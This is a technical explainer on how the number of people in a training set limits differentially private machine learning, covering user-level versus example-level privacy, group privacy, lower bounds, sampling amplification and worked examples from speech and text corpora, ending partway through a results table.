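# How the number of people in a training set limits differentially private learning

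## What differential privacy protects and what must be counted

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing something computed from personal data, such as an average or a machine-learning model, while limiting what anyone can learn from it about one person. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. To train a model this way, a developer caps how far each person's data can move the model and adds enough random noise to mask a move of that size. The noise needed to hide one person stays about the same size however many people take part, so it does little damage when spread over a million people but can obscure the patterns the model is meant to learn when spread over only a hundred.

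Dataset builders usually report size in hours, sentences or images, which is a poor guide to how many people the privacy noise is averaged over. *Libriheavy* (2023) describes a corpus of public audiobooks whose largest portion contains 50,794 hours of speech from 6,736 readers, about seven and a half hours each. It cuts the audio into pieces of 2 to 30 seconds, which gives at least six million pieces, or an average of at least 900 per reader. Hiding one piece among six million is a far weaker guarantee than hiding one reader among 6,736. The readers are the contributors, so the population (N) is the number of readers, and the examples per contributor (m) are the pieces from each reader.

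### What ε and δ promise

Two datasets are neighbours if they match except that one of them lacks a single person's data. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, training is nearly as likely to produce any given model without a person's data as with it. Epsilon (ε) caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break the cap. Smaller values of either mean stronger protection.

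Differential privacy has a precursor in a survey method for embarrassing questions, which Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, dates to 1965. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and say yes or no according to the second flip. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, works through the numbers for a question about illegal drugs. A user says yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25%, a ratio of three, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A yes proves little about the person who gave it, but the total is still informative. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second flip, which leaves 150 yeses among about 500 truthful answers, or 30%. The coin flips give that estimate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage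 points with 1,000 respondents, and 27 points with 10 respondents at the same ε.

How much an attacker can conclude at a given ε has an exact ceiling. The attacker in the theory is a strong one, who, as Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, put it, already knows everybody's data except the target's. If this attacker starts at even odds on whether the target took part, the chance of guessing right is at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), according to Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. For an attacker who starts with some other suspicion p, a bound in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) gives a final suspicion of at most 1/(1 + e^−ε · (1 − p)/p). *That which we call private* (2019) bounds a third quantity: the share of real participants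 an attack identifies is at most e^ε times the share of outsiders it wrongly accuses, plus δ. With δ at zero, the three formulas give these ceilings:

| ε | Correct guesses, starting from even odds | A 1% suspicion can rise to | Participants caught while wrongly accusing 1 outsider in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

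At ε = 1, the attacker learns something, but not enough to act on. At ε = 10, the attacker can be nearly certain, and the guarantee meaningfully limits only attackers who can tolerate almost no false accusations. At ε = 1,000, the upper limit on the attacker's confidence differs from certainty only in the 435th decimal place. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, 2023) treats ε as useful in practice only below 10, and reports a calculated ε of 1.1 million for one speech model trained on 34,753 real speakers.

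The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everyone else's data. Real attackers seldom know that much, so they may do much worse than the bound allows. Lowy and colleagues analysed a weaker attacker, who knows a pool of candidates and knows that a random half of them went into the training set. For one standard privacy mechanism and certain populations, a guarantee of ε = 7.5 limited this attacker to 52.5% correct guesses, when random guessing would get 50%. A large ε therefore means only that the proof no longer rules out exposure, and the actual risk has to be measured.

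Cyffers also argues that no value of ε means much outside its context. A survey needs ε = 1.1 to return the true answer to a yes-or-no question 75% of the time, but about 9.3 to return a person's true favourite emoji, out of 3,790, equally often. This is a good reason not to compare ε across unrelated tasks, but it applies less when the task stays the same and only the number of people changes.

### One recording or one person

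The formula works for any definition of neighbour, and researchers have used two. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) compares them: neighbours differ by one training example under example-level privacy, and by all of one user's examples under user-level privacy. The data that the guarantee hides is called the privacy unit. Like example-level privacy, *event-level privacy* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers a single row or transaction. Speech researchers who treat each speaker as one user use the term speaker-level privacy.

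The difference between protecting one example and protecting one person hardly matters if everyone supplies one record. But if an audiobook reader supplies 900 recordings, removing one barely changes the model, because the other 899 have the same voice and accent and were probably made with the same microphone. Example-level privacy is easy to provide here, but it guarantees very little about whether an attacker can tell that this reader took part.

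*Sotto Voce* (Shoemate, Jett and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this. The researchers trained a classifier of short speech sounds on about four hours of LibriSpeech, a corpus of clean read speech, plus half an hour of one person, JB, talking spontaneously in a classroom. With ordinary training, adding JB's data made the model far more accurate on JB's voice, including on recordings kept out of training. Anyone who tested the model on JB's voice could therefore infer that JB was in the data, without having any of the training recordings. Clipping and noise removed this gain in accuracy, even at privacy parameters that Shoemate and colleagues call too large for releasing a model.

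*Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a speaker's exposure builds up from one recording to the next. The paper studies the release of disguised recordings rather than model training, but repeated exposure adds up in the same way. One method it tests adds fresh noise to a numerical description of the speaker's voice for every recording. Near ε = 500 per recording, an attacker's error rate was about 40% with one disguised sample of the target's voice and about 33% with five, where 50% is pure guessing. Another method draws one substitute voice per speaker and reuses it for everything that speaker says. With that method, five samples helped the attacker no more than one.

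Example-level privacy also protects people unequally. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a training set from the Enron corpus, a standard research collection of real office email. The median sender had 2 emails in it and the most prolific had 5,049. A guarantee for each email protects the most prolific sender much less than the median sender.

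### Group privacy: converting a guarantee per record into one per person

A rule known as group privacy puts a number on the gap. Suppose a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for single records, and two datasets differ in k records. Change the records one at a time. After one change the probability of any result is at most e^ε times its new value, plus δ. After two it is at most e^2ε times the value, plus δ(1 + e^ε), because the second δ passes through the first multiplication. Continuing to k gives the form stated in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021):

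- ε becomes kε
- δ becomes δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Take a corpus with 100 recordings per person and an excellent guarantee for each recording, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. For the person, ε is 100 × 0.1 = 10. The fraction is about 22,025/0.105, or 209,000, so δ comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. An attacker whom the guarantee holds to 52.5% on any one recording may reach near-certainty about the speaker. (Some papers, among them *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023), use a looser version, k · e^(kε) · δ, which here gives about 2 × 10⁻³. Both are valid, but figures from the two do not compare.)

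The value of δ should be well below 1/N, where N is the number of contributors, because a procedure that published everything about one randomly chosen contributor would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and a δ of about 1/N. For a corpus with 6,736 speakers, 1/N is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the converted δ is larger than that.

At the same ε of 0.1 per email, the median Enron sender has an overall ε of 0.2 and the most prolific has 505. An audiobook reader with 900 pieces has an overall ε of 90 and a bound on δ greater than 1, which gives no privacy guarantee.

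These figures are upper bounds that hold for any procedure, and they can be much too pessimistic for a specific one. McMahan and colleagues judged the conversion impractical for language models, where one user may contribute thousands of examples. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) later showed that the standard private training algorithm needs orders of magnitude less noise than the general rule calls for. It also showed that the true privacy loss grows almost linearly with the number of examples per person, so people who contribute many examples are still harder to protect. The general rule also protects more than user-level privacy requires. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) points out that group privacy covers any m records, including records from m different people, while user-level privacy has to cover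 only records from the same person.

### Private training in four steps

A developer can avoid the conversion by building training around people from the start. McMahan and colleagues did this for language models, and most user-level training since has followed the same outline. Each round has four steps.

1. Sample. The developer draws contributors at random, each with the same probability, the sampling rate (q). The number expected in a round is the cohort (B).
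2. Clip. From each sampled person's data the developer computes one update, a proposed change to the model's weights, and shrinks it if its length exceeds a fixed limit, the clipping norm (C).
3. Average. The developer averages the clipped updates over the cohort.
4. Add noise. The developer adds random numbers from a bell curve, whose width depends on C, and applies the result to the model.

Training repeats the round hundreds or thousands of times. A calculation called a privacy accountant gives the final ε and δ from the amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of rounds.

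From the second step on, a person's recordings no longer count separately. Someone with 900 recordings and someone with 10 face the same limit on how much they can change the model in a round, though the extra 890 may make the first person's update a better guide to how they speak. If the developer samples and clips single recordings instead, the same four steps give example-level privacy.

All of this assumes that the developer knows which records belong to whom. Chua and colleagues could use the sender's address to identify contributors in the Enron emails, but their other dataset, a collection of book summaries, did not name the authors, so they made each book the privacy unit. If a speaker is given two identifiers by mistake, they count as two contributors, and by the group privacy rule that speaker's ε can be twice the stated value.

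### Utility and the achievable tradeoff

Utility means how well the finished model does its job. For a keyboard model that might be the share of next words it predicts correctly. For a speech recogniser it is usually the word error rate (WER), the share of words it gets wrong. Privacy can greatly reduce utility. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, Cyffers cites about 90% accuracy for the best ordinary model and 39.2% for one trained entirely under differential privacy at ε = 8.

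For a given task and population, the achievable tradeoff is the boundary between the combinations of ε and accuracy that some training method can reach and those that no method can. A single experiment shows that one combination is reachable, but that combination may be far from the boundary. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), which treats computing power as a third quantity to trade against privacy and utility, found that well-chosen settings needed 5 to 100 times less computation than baseline settings for comparable results. A model trained on few people may therefore perform poorly because of poor settings or too little computation, and only a proof can establish that no method could have done better.

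If the task and the computing budget are fixed, the tradeoff is between accuracy, ε and N, and we can fix two of them and solve for the third. A hospital with 3,000 patients and an ε that its lawyers have approved wants the best accuracy it can get. A company whose product is useless above a certain error rate wants the smallest ε it can achieve with the number of customers it has. Someone planning a new corpus, with targets for accuracy and ε already set, wants to know how many people to recruit.

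All three questions can be answered for the coin-flip survey because it is so simple. With 1,000 people and ε = 1.1, the coin flips add an error of 2.7 percentage points to the result. To cut that to 1 point with the same people, the surveyor has to let them tell the truth more often, which raises ε to about 2.5. To do so while keeping ε at 1.1, the surveyor needs 7,500 people. These numbers do not apply to model training, which adds noise to an average over many people rather than to each person's answer. A developer can explore the first two questions by training on the data at hand. The third concerns people who have not been recruited yet, and researchers approach it either with proofs or with an extrapolated guarantee, an ε computed for a larger population than the one that trained the model.

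## Mathematical bounds on how many people are needed

Proofs can set a minimum number of people that every training method needs, but only for tasks simple enough to analyse. If a task needs "of order √d/ε" people, it needs some constant times √d/ε, and the proofs usually leave out the constant and any logarithmic factors.

### A floor of about 1/ε people

The simplest limit follows from group privacy. When δ = 0, replacing the data of all N people changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(Nε). With ten people and ε = 0.01, that factor is 1.105. A result that occurs half the time on one dataset must then occur at least 45% of the time on any other dataset of ten people, even one that has nothing in common with the first, so the output depends very little on the data.

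Levy and colleagues used this to bound the error. Suppose all N people hold the same number, either +1 or −1, and the algorithm has to report which. When δ = 0, its probability of being wrong, averaged over the two cases, is at least 1/(1 + e^(Nε)). That is 47.5% when Nε is 0.1, 27% when Nε is 1, and 0.7% when Nε is 5. The same limit applies to an attacker guessing whether one person took part, but with ε in place of Nε, because here everyone's data differs between the two cases. The bound does not depend on the number of examples per person (m), because someone who contributes a million copies of +1 still counts as one person to change. Even unlimited data from a fixed number of people therefore cannot bring the error to zero.

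At ε = 1 this minimum is a handful of people, and any real corpus exceeds it. The minimum is higher if the true value could be anywhere on an infinite line. For any dataset, there is then some interval where the algorithm almost never answers. If everyone's data were moved into that interval, group privacy would still limit the probability of an answer there to at most a negligible amount plus the enlarged δ for a group of N people. With a starting δ of 10⁻⁶, this limit reaches 50% only at 14 people for ε = 1, and at 109 people for ε = 0.1. Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan (2021), in *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users*, proved that estimating a mean to any finite accuracy requires on the order of (1/ε) · log(1/δ) people. They also proved that this many are enough if each person has unlimited data, no matter how many dimensions the mean has.

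### The error of a private average

Private training consists largely of averaging people's updates and adding noise, so an average is a natural next case to analyse. Suppose each of N people holds one vector of d numbers, with Euclidean length at most 1. The analyst wants to estimate the mean of the population these people come from, and the estimate has two sources of error.

The first is sampling error. A different N people would have given a slightly different average, and the average typically differs from the population mean by an amount of order 1/√N.

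Privacy adds the second. Replacing one person's vector moves the average by at most 2/N, and to hide a move of that size the analyst adds noise of order 1/(Nε) to each of the d numbers. Every number needs the full amount, because one person's change could fall entirely on any one of them. By Pythagoras, d independent errors of this size make a vector of length √d/(Nε). Together:

error ≈ 1/√N + √d/(Nε)

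For an error of about α, neither term can be much larger than α, so the analyst needs

N ≈ 1/α² + √d/(αε)

Suppose α = 0.1 and ε = 1. If each person supplies one number, keeping the sampling error within α requires 100 people, and privacy requires only 10 more. If each person supplies a million numbers, sampling still requires 100 people, but privacy requires 10,000. The privacy error is larger than the sampling error whenever N is below d/ε². Doubling the number of people halves the privacy error but reduces the sampling error by only 29%.

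The missing constant matters in practice. For ε up to 1, the standard recipe adds noise to each number with a standard deviation of (2/N) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which at δ = 10⁻⁶ makes the privacy error 10.6 times larger than the bare formula gives. Suppose the 6,736 readers in the audiobook corpus each supplied one vector of a million numbers. At ε = 1, the sampling error would be 0.012 and the privacy error about 1.6. No vector in the data is longer than 1, so always answering zero would give a smaller error. Reducing the privacy error to 0.1 would take about 106,000 readers.

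### Why no method can avoid the √d

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) showed in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* that a cleverer method cannot reduce the noise needed for this kind of task. In their setting, each person has d yes-or-no attributes, and the analyst wants to estimate the share of people with each attribute to within ±1/3, which is very rough. This requires a sample of order log d people without privacy, but of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, with privacy.

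Their proof uses a fingerprinting code, a tool for tracing pirated films. A studio hides a different string of d bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy. Several customers may compare their copies and combine them into a pirated one, but where all their codewords have the same bit, they cannot detect it, so it remains in the pirated copy. The code is designed so that the studio can trace any such copy to at least one of the pirates and almost never accuses an innocent customer.

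Now suppose each person's record is a codeword, and a private algorithm estimates the share of ones in each position to within 1/3. Each estimate is then rounded to 0 or 1. If all N people have a 1 in some position, the true share is 1, so the estimate is at least 2/3 and rounds to 1. Similarly, if they all have a 0, the estimate rounds to 0. The rounded answers are therefore a pirated copy that the N people could have made, so the studio's tracing procedure can identify one of them.

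Since the tracer usually identifies somebody, it identifies at least one person in the dataset with a probability of order 1/N. If that person's data were removed, the probability of identifying them would fall far below 1/N, because the tracer rarely identifies people who are not in the dataset. Differential privacy does not allow such a drop when ε is moderate and δ is well below 1/N. So wherever a fingerprinting code for N people exists, no algorithm can be both private and accurate on N people. The best known codes, due to Gábor Tardos, are about N² bits long for N people. With d attributes, they cover up to about √d people, so an accurate private algorithm needs more people than that.

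A padding argument shows how the bound depends on accuracy. Suppose an algorithm achieves an error α smaller than 1/3 on N people. An analyst with only 3αN people could add copies of one publicly known record to bring the total to N, run the algorithm and subtract the copies' contribution. The error on the real people would grow by a factor of 1/(3α), to 1/3. The existing bound gives the minimum number of real people needed for an error of 1/3, so N must be at least 1/(3α) times that minimum. A similar argument supplies the factor 1/ε. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, later improved the bound to √(d · log(1/δ))/ε people for a fixed accuracy, which is optimal up to a constant.

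### From averages to trained models

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended these limits from averages to model fitting. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the parameters with the lowest total loss on the training data. They assumed that each person's loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and that it changes no faster than the parameters do. With d parameters, the best private method's average loss per person exceeds the true minimum by an amount of order √d/(Nε), the same order as the privacy error of the mean.

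The proof of the lower bound uses a task in which fitting a model amounts to estimating a mean. Each person's data is a vector, and the model's parameters form a vector of length at most 1. A person's loss is lower the more closely the parameter vector lines up with their own, so the best parameters point in the direction of the average of everyone's vectors. In the hard datasets, this average has a length known in advance. If a private algorithm achieved a low enough loss, the analyst could multiply the direction it found by the known length and get a private estimate of the mean that is more accurate than the fingerprinting argument allows.

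The upper bound comes from noisy gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm picks one person at random, adds noise to that person's gradient (the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the loss), and moves the parameters slightly. After N² steps, the excess loss is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. If every loss also curves upward by a minimum amount around its lowest point, the excess loss scales with the square of the error in the parameters. It is then of order d/(N²ε²), which falls faster as people are added.

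For every private algorithm, there is some dataset on which its error is at least on the order of √d/(Nε). The datasets in the proof use all d directions, but real data may use far fewer, so a neural network's large parameter count doesn't by itself make private training hopeless. Suppose all the gradients lie in a space of only 100 directions, and the developer knows which ones. The developer can then discard noise outside those directions, and √100 replaces √d. In the example with 6,736 readers and a million numbers, the privacy error drops from 1.6 to 0.016, about the size of the sampling error. In linear models the developer doesn't need to know the directions, because noise in a direction where none of the people have data doesn't change their predictions.

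For other models, the developer has to find the directions in either private or public data. Using the private data uses up part of the privacy guarantee. Using public data, as public pretraining may do implicitly, works only if that data resembles the private data. Any part of the gradient outside the chosen space is lost. Restricting the gradient to this space therefore weakens the dependence on d by an amount that has to be measured for each model, but it doesn't change the factor 1/(Nε).

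### What extra examples from each person buy

So far each person has supplied one vector. Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning discrete distributions*, asked what happens when each supplies m examples. Imagine a keyboard maker who wants to know how often people type each of k words, with the errors over all k words adding up to at most α. The obvious method is to add up everybody's counts and put noise on the totals. With that method the number of people needed is of order

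k/(mα²) + k/(αε)

The first term, for sampling, shrinks as people supply more words. The second, for privacy, does not. A person with m words can shift the totals by up to 2m, so the noise has to grow in proportion to m. The totals grow in proportion to m as well, and the two cancel. Liu and colleagues proved that every method that looks only at the summed counts has this problem. They then designed one that looks at each person's counts separately and needs of order

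k/(mα²) + k/(√m · αε)

people, provided there are at least about √k/ε of them. For k = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Words per person (m) | People needed for sampling | Added for privacy, summed counts | Added for privacy, separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

If each person contributes one word, the keyboard maker needs 110,000 people. If each contributes 100 words, it needs 11,000 people with summed counts, nearly all of them to protect privacy, and 2,000 with the better method. Those 2,000 people supply 200,000 words, almost twice the 110,000 words needed when each person contributes one.

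The saving is possible because a person's average over m examples is steadier than a single example. If everyone draws from the same distribution, personal averages stray from the population mean by only about 1/√m. They form a tight cluster, and if the analyst can find the cluster, hiding one person means hiding a move within it instead of a move across the whole range. Levy and colleagues do this for means in two stages. They first locate the cluster roughly, with a private version of the median. Then they clip each person's average to a small region around that location, average the results and add noise in proportion to the size of the region. The error becomes

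1/√(mN) + √d/(Nε√m)

Quadrupling the number of examples per person halves the privacy error, while quadrupling the number of people cuts it to a quarter. For a fixed total of a million recordings, the sampling error is the same whether they come from 10,000 people with 100 each or 1,000 people with 1,000 each, but the privacy error is 3.2 times as large with 1,000 people.

Levy and colleagues' method needs at least on the order of √d/ε people to work, because it locates the cluster one coordinate at a time. Splitting the privacy guarantee ε over d coordinates leaves about ε/√d for each, which raises the minimum number of people from 1/ε to √d/ε. Esfandiari and colleagues removed this requirement by choosing a point in all d dimensions at once, strongly favoring points near many people's averages. Their method achieves nearly the same error with as few as (1/ε) · log(1/δ) people, and it tolerates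 arbitrary corruption of up to 49% of them when the population is small (at most about √d).

The newest result, for data with rare extreme values, is in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*. Lowy (2026) found the best achievable error, up to logarithmic factors, for estimating means and fitting convex models, and an algorithm that reaches it with about 1/ε people. The error has the two terms above plus a third for the extremes. If the analyst can assume only that the data has a variance of at most 1, the third term is √(√d/(Nmε)). With a million dimensions, ε = 1, and 10,000 people who supply 100 examples each, sampling contributes an error of 0.001, ordinary variation between personal averages contributes 0.01, and extremes contribute 0.03. The third term depends on the number of people and the examples per person only through their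 product, Nm. Where extremes cause most of the error, collecting more from the same people therefore helps as much as recruiting new ones, which is an exception to the rule that people count for more than examples. The exception matters less when the data has stronger limits on its extremes. If the fourth moment is also at most 1, the third term in the example drops to 0.006.

The factor √m had appeared in so many separate problems that Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023) looked for a common cause. Their paper, *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*, shows how to convert almost any example-level private algorithm into a user-level one that needs about √m times fewer people for its privacy. Group privacy bounds the privacy loss from replacing all m of a person's examples at mε, because every replacement could shift the output in the same direction. If the old and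 new examples come from the same distribution, the shifts mostly cancel, as steps in a random walk do, and the typical loss is about √m · ε. For m = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1 instead of 10, before a logarithmic factor.

A privacy guarantee has to hold for every dataset, not just typical ones. So the converted algorithm first runs a private test for whether the data is close to an untypical dataset, and returns no answer if it is. The construction is mainly of theoretical interest, because it is too slow to run on real problems and its privacy term scales as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for the specialised methods.

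At the other extreme, each person has enough data to solve the task alone. Everyone works out an answer from their own data, and the analyst holds a private vote. Changing one person's data changes only one vote, so a clear winner needs a lead of only about log(1/δ)/ε votes. But people with different samples usually arrive at slightly different answers, which splits the vote. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* solves this with shared randomness. Each person computes a probability for every candidate answer, then draws one using the same random numbers as everyone else, so people with similar probabilities nearly always draw the same answer. On the order of log(1/δ)/ε people are then enough for any yes-or-no classification task that can be learned privately at all, however complicated.

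This result requires a large amount of data from each person. According to Ghazi and colleagues, a later extension to general tasks needs about n² examples per person when the example-level algorithm needs n in total. A task that originally takes 10,000 examples would therefore need about 100 million from each person. The result also does not carry over to guarantees with δ = 0. For classification under those guarantees, Ghazi and colleagues proved that the number of people needed is always at least a measure of the task's complexity divided by ε, no matter how much data each person has.

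### When people differ

Every bound in which extra examples per person reduce the number of people needed assumes that everyone's data comes from the same distribution. If that assumption is false, the privacy guarantee still holds for everyone, but the model may be less accurate than promised.

Collecting more recordings per person reduces the noise required, but only up to a point. Suppose one person's recordings scatter around that person's own mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the personal means scatter around the population mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averages over m recordings then have a spread of √(0.01 + 1/m). Going from 1 recording per person to 100 shrinks the spread from 1.0 to 0.14, so the noise can also shrink about sevenfold. Going from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the spread only to 0.10. Further recordings make each person's average more precise but don't reduce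 the differences between people, which the noise must still mask. If a developer clips more tightly anyway, the averages of the people furthest from the population mean will be clipped. Speech data normally has this limit because a speaker's accent and voice are present in all their recordings.

In the extreme case, each person supplies m copies of a single record, and increasing m does not help. Levy and colleagues conclude that real data lies somewhere between this case and identical distributions, so adding people always helps more than the same increase in examples per person. They also proved that differences between people's distributions do little harm if they are very small. Let Δ be the largest gap in probability, for any event, between one person's distribution and a common one. If losses range from 0 to 1, the extra loss is at most (mN + 2)Δ. For 1,000 people with 100 examples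 each, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires a Δ of about one in ten million. Real speakers differ far more than that, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for their data. This is only an upper bound, though, and the methods may work with much larger differences in practice.

People also contribute different amounts of data, but the formulas use the same m for everyone. Liu and colleagues extended their method to unequal contributions by replacing m with the median contribution. Levy and colleagues suggest the same substitution and leave the best achievable rates as an open question. On the Enron emails, this would set m to 2, and the formula would take almost no account of the thousands of emails from the heaviest senders. The problem was still open in late 2025, at least for local privacy. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025), which studies how to check whether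 data is spread evenly over all possible values, lists unequal sample counts and differing distributions as future work, and calls it "not at all obvious" how to handle unequal counts neatly.

### Local privacy: noise before the data leaves

All of these bounds assume a trusted party who sees the raw data and adds noise once, at the end. Under local privacy there is no such party, so each person adds noise before sending anything. The coin-flip survey works this way, which is why it needed 7,500 people for an error of one percentage point at ε = 1.1. A trusted surveyor who counted the true answers and added noise to the total would need about 130 people to get the same error from the added noise.

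In the local method, each of N people adds noise of order 1/ε to one number. The noise partly cancels, leaving an error of order 1/(ε√N) in the average. A trusted party adds noise only once, leaving an error of order 1/(εN). For an error of α, the local method therefore needs on the order of 1/(α²ε²) people, and the trusted method 1/(αε). Halving ε quadruples the first number and doubles the second. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, they are 10,000 and 100. If each person contributes d numbers, the requirements grow to d/(α²ε²) and √d/(αε). For a million numbers at α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the local method needs 100 million people and the trusted method 10,000, which makes the local method impractical for almost anyone without a very large user base.

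Under local privacy, each person adds their own noise, so it is easy to give different people different levels of protection. *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* (Aliakbarpour, Fallah and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds for estimating means in this setting, and the two agree up to a constant. The result covers people who choose different values of ε, so it does not settle the question of unequal amounts of data.

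Under local privacy, having more examples per person can greatly reduce the number of people needed. In the parity problem, each example has d yes-or-no features, and its label indicates whether the number of yeses in a secret subset of the features is odd. With one example per person, the number of people needed to learn the subset under local privacy grows exponentially with d. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* shows that on the order of d/ε² people are enough if each has about d³ examples. With a trusted party, the figure is d/ε. The paper's lower bound is also d/ε in both settings, so a better local method might avoid the second factor of 1/ε for learning problems of this kind.

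## How the number of people enters the noise and the privacy calculation

For a single private average over N people, the error from privacy is of order √d/(Nε). Private training takes thousands of averages, each over a random cohort instead of the whole population. N then limits how many people the noise in each round is divided among, and it affects how likely any one person is to be in the cohort.

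### The noise on an averaged update

Clipping limits each sampled person's update to length C, so adding or removing one person changes the sum of the updates by at most C. To hide that change, the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of zC to every coordinate of the sum. The noise multiplier (z) is therefore the size of the noise relative to the most that one person can contribute. Dividing the noisy sum by the cohort (B) gives the averaged update, and the noise left on each of its coordinates has a standard deviation of

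s = zC/B

The privacy of a round depends on z, and the damage to the model depends on s. A larger cohort lowers s without changing z. With C = 15 and z = 1, s is 0.15 for a cohort of 100 and 0.003 for a cohort of 5,000. When C is 1, s equals the noise-batch ratio, z/B.

B is the expected cohort size, which is fixed, although random sampling makes the actual size vary. If the developer divided by the actual size, each person would affect the divisor as well as the sum. The bound McMahan and colleagues proved for that case requires twice as much noise, and the fixed divisor worked just as well in their experiments.

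### How random sampling lowers ε

The developer draws each person with probability q = B/N and keeps the draw secret. In a round that leaves a person out, their data cannot affect the result. Suppose that a round would have a guarantee of ε, with δ = 0, if the person were certain to take part, and that some result has probability p without them. With probability 1 − q they are left out, and the result still has probability p. With probability q they take part, and its probability is at most e^ε · p. Overall it is at most p · (1 + q(e^ε − 1)), so the ε of the round falls to

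ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

This effect is called amplification by sampling. When ε is small, the result is close to qε. At a sampling rate of q = 1%, an ε of 1 falls to 0.017, but an ε of 5 falls only to 0.91 and an ε of 10 to 5.4. With too little noise, a single round reveals that a person took part in it, and sampling only lowers the chance that the person is included.

A developer with a larger population can therefore enlarge the cohort at the same q, which reduces the noise on the average, or keep the cohort and let q fall, which reduces ε. McMahan and colleagues calculated ε for several combinations, setting δ to N^−1.1:

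| Population (N) | Cohort (B) | z | δ | ε after 1 round | ε after 10,000 rounds | ε after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.97 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.17 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.73 | 8.49 | 187 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

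Going from 100,000 people with a cohort of 100 to a million with a cohort of 1,000 reduces the noise on the average by a factor of ten without making privacy worse. Both cases have the same q and z, and ε is slightly higher for the million only because δ is stricter. If the population instead grows from a million to a billion while the cohort stays at 1,000, the noise stays the same, and ε after a million rounds falls from 8.13 to 0.88.

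### A formula in which the cohort cancels

Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found a simple approximation for the ε of a whole training run of T rounds. It is accurate when z is at least about 2:

ε ≈ η² + 2η · √ln(1/δ), where η = q√T/(√2 · z)

To see where N enters, replace q with B/N and z with sB/C. The cohort cancels:

η = C√T/(√2 · sN)

If the noise on the average and the number of rounds are fixed, ε then depends on the size of the population and hardly at all on the size of the cohort, as long as the cohort is large enough to keep z above 2. When η is small, ε is proportional to 1/N. Solving for s gives a whole noise vector with a length of order √(dT)/(Nε) for a model with d parameters. This is √T times the privacy error of a single average, because the developer publishes T averages.

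When η is large, its square dominates and ε falls roughly as 1/N². Sander and colleagues trained image classifiers on parts of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with each image as its own privacy unit. They kept the batch at 4,096 images, z at 3 and the number of steps at 2,500. Going from 5,000 to 25,000 images cut ε elevenfold, from 150.3 to 13.7, and raised accuracy from 59.9% to 71.1%. Going to 50,000 images cut ε further to 7.1 and raised accuracy to 74.0%.

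### The ceiling on the noise multiplier

A cohort can't contain more people than the population. If training tolerates noise s on the average, then z = sB/C, and since B is at most N,

z ≤ sN/C

The only way past this ceiling is to find more people or to make training tolerate more noise.

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, ran into the ceiling with a model that predicts the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The data came from 342,477 users. Without privacy the model reached 25.15% accuracy, and the researchers set a target of 24.5%. With C = 1 and 1,600 rounds, the standard four-step method met this target with noise of up to 0.00007 on the average. They then calculated ε for different cohorts and populations at that noise level, with δ = 10⁻⁶:

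| Population | Cohort | z | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342,477 | 100 | 0.007 | 17.8 million |
| 342,477 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 77,100 |
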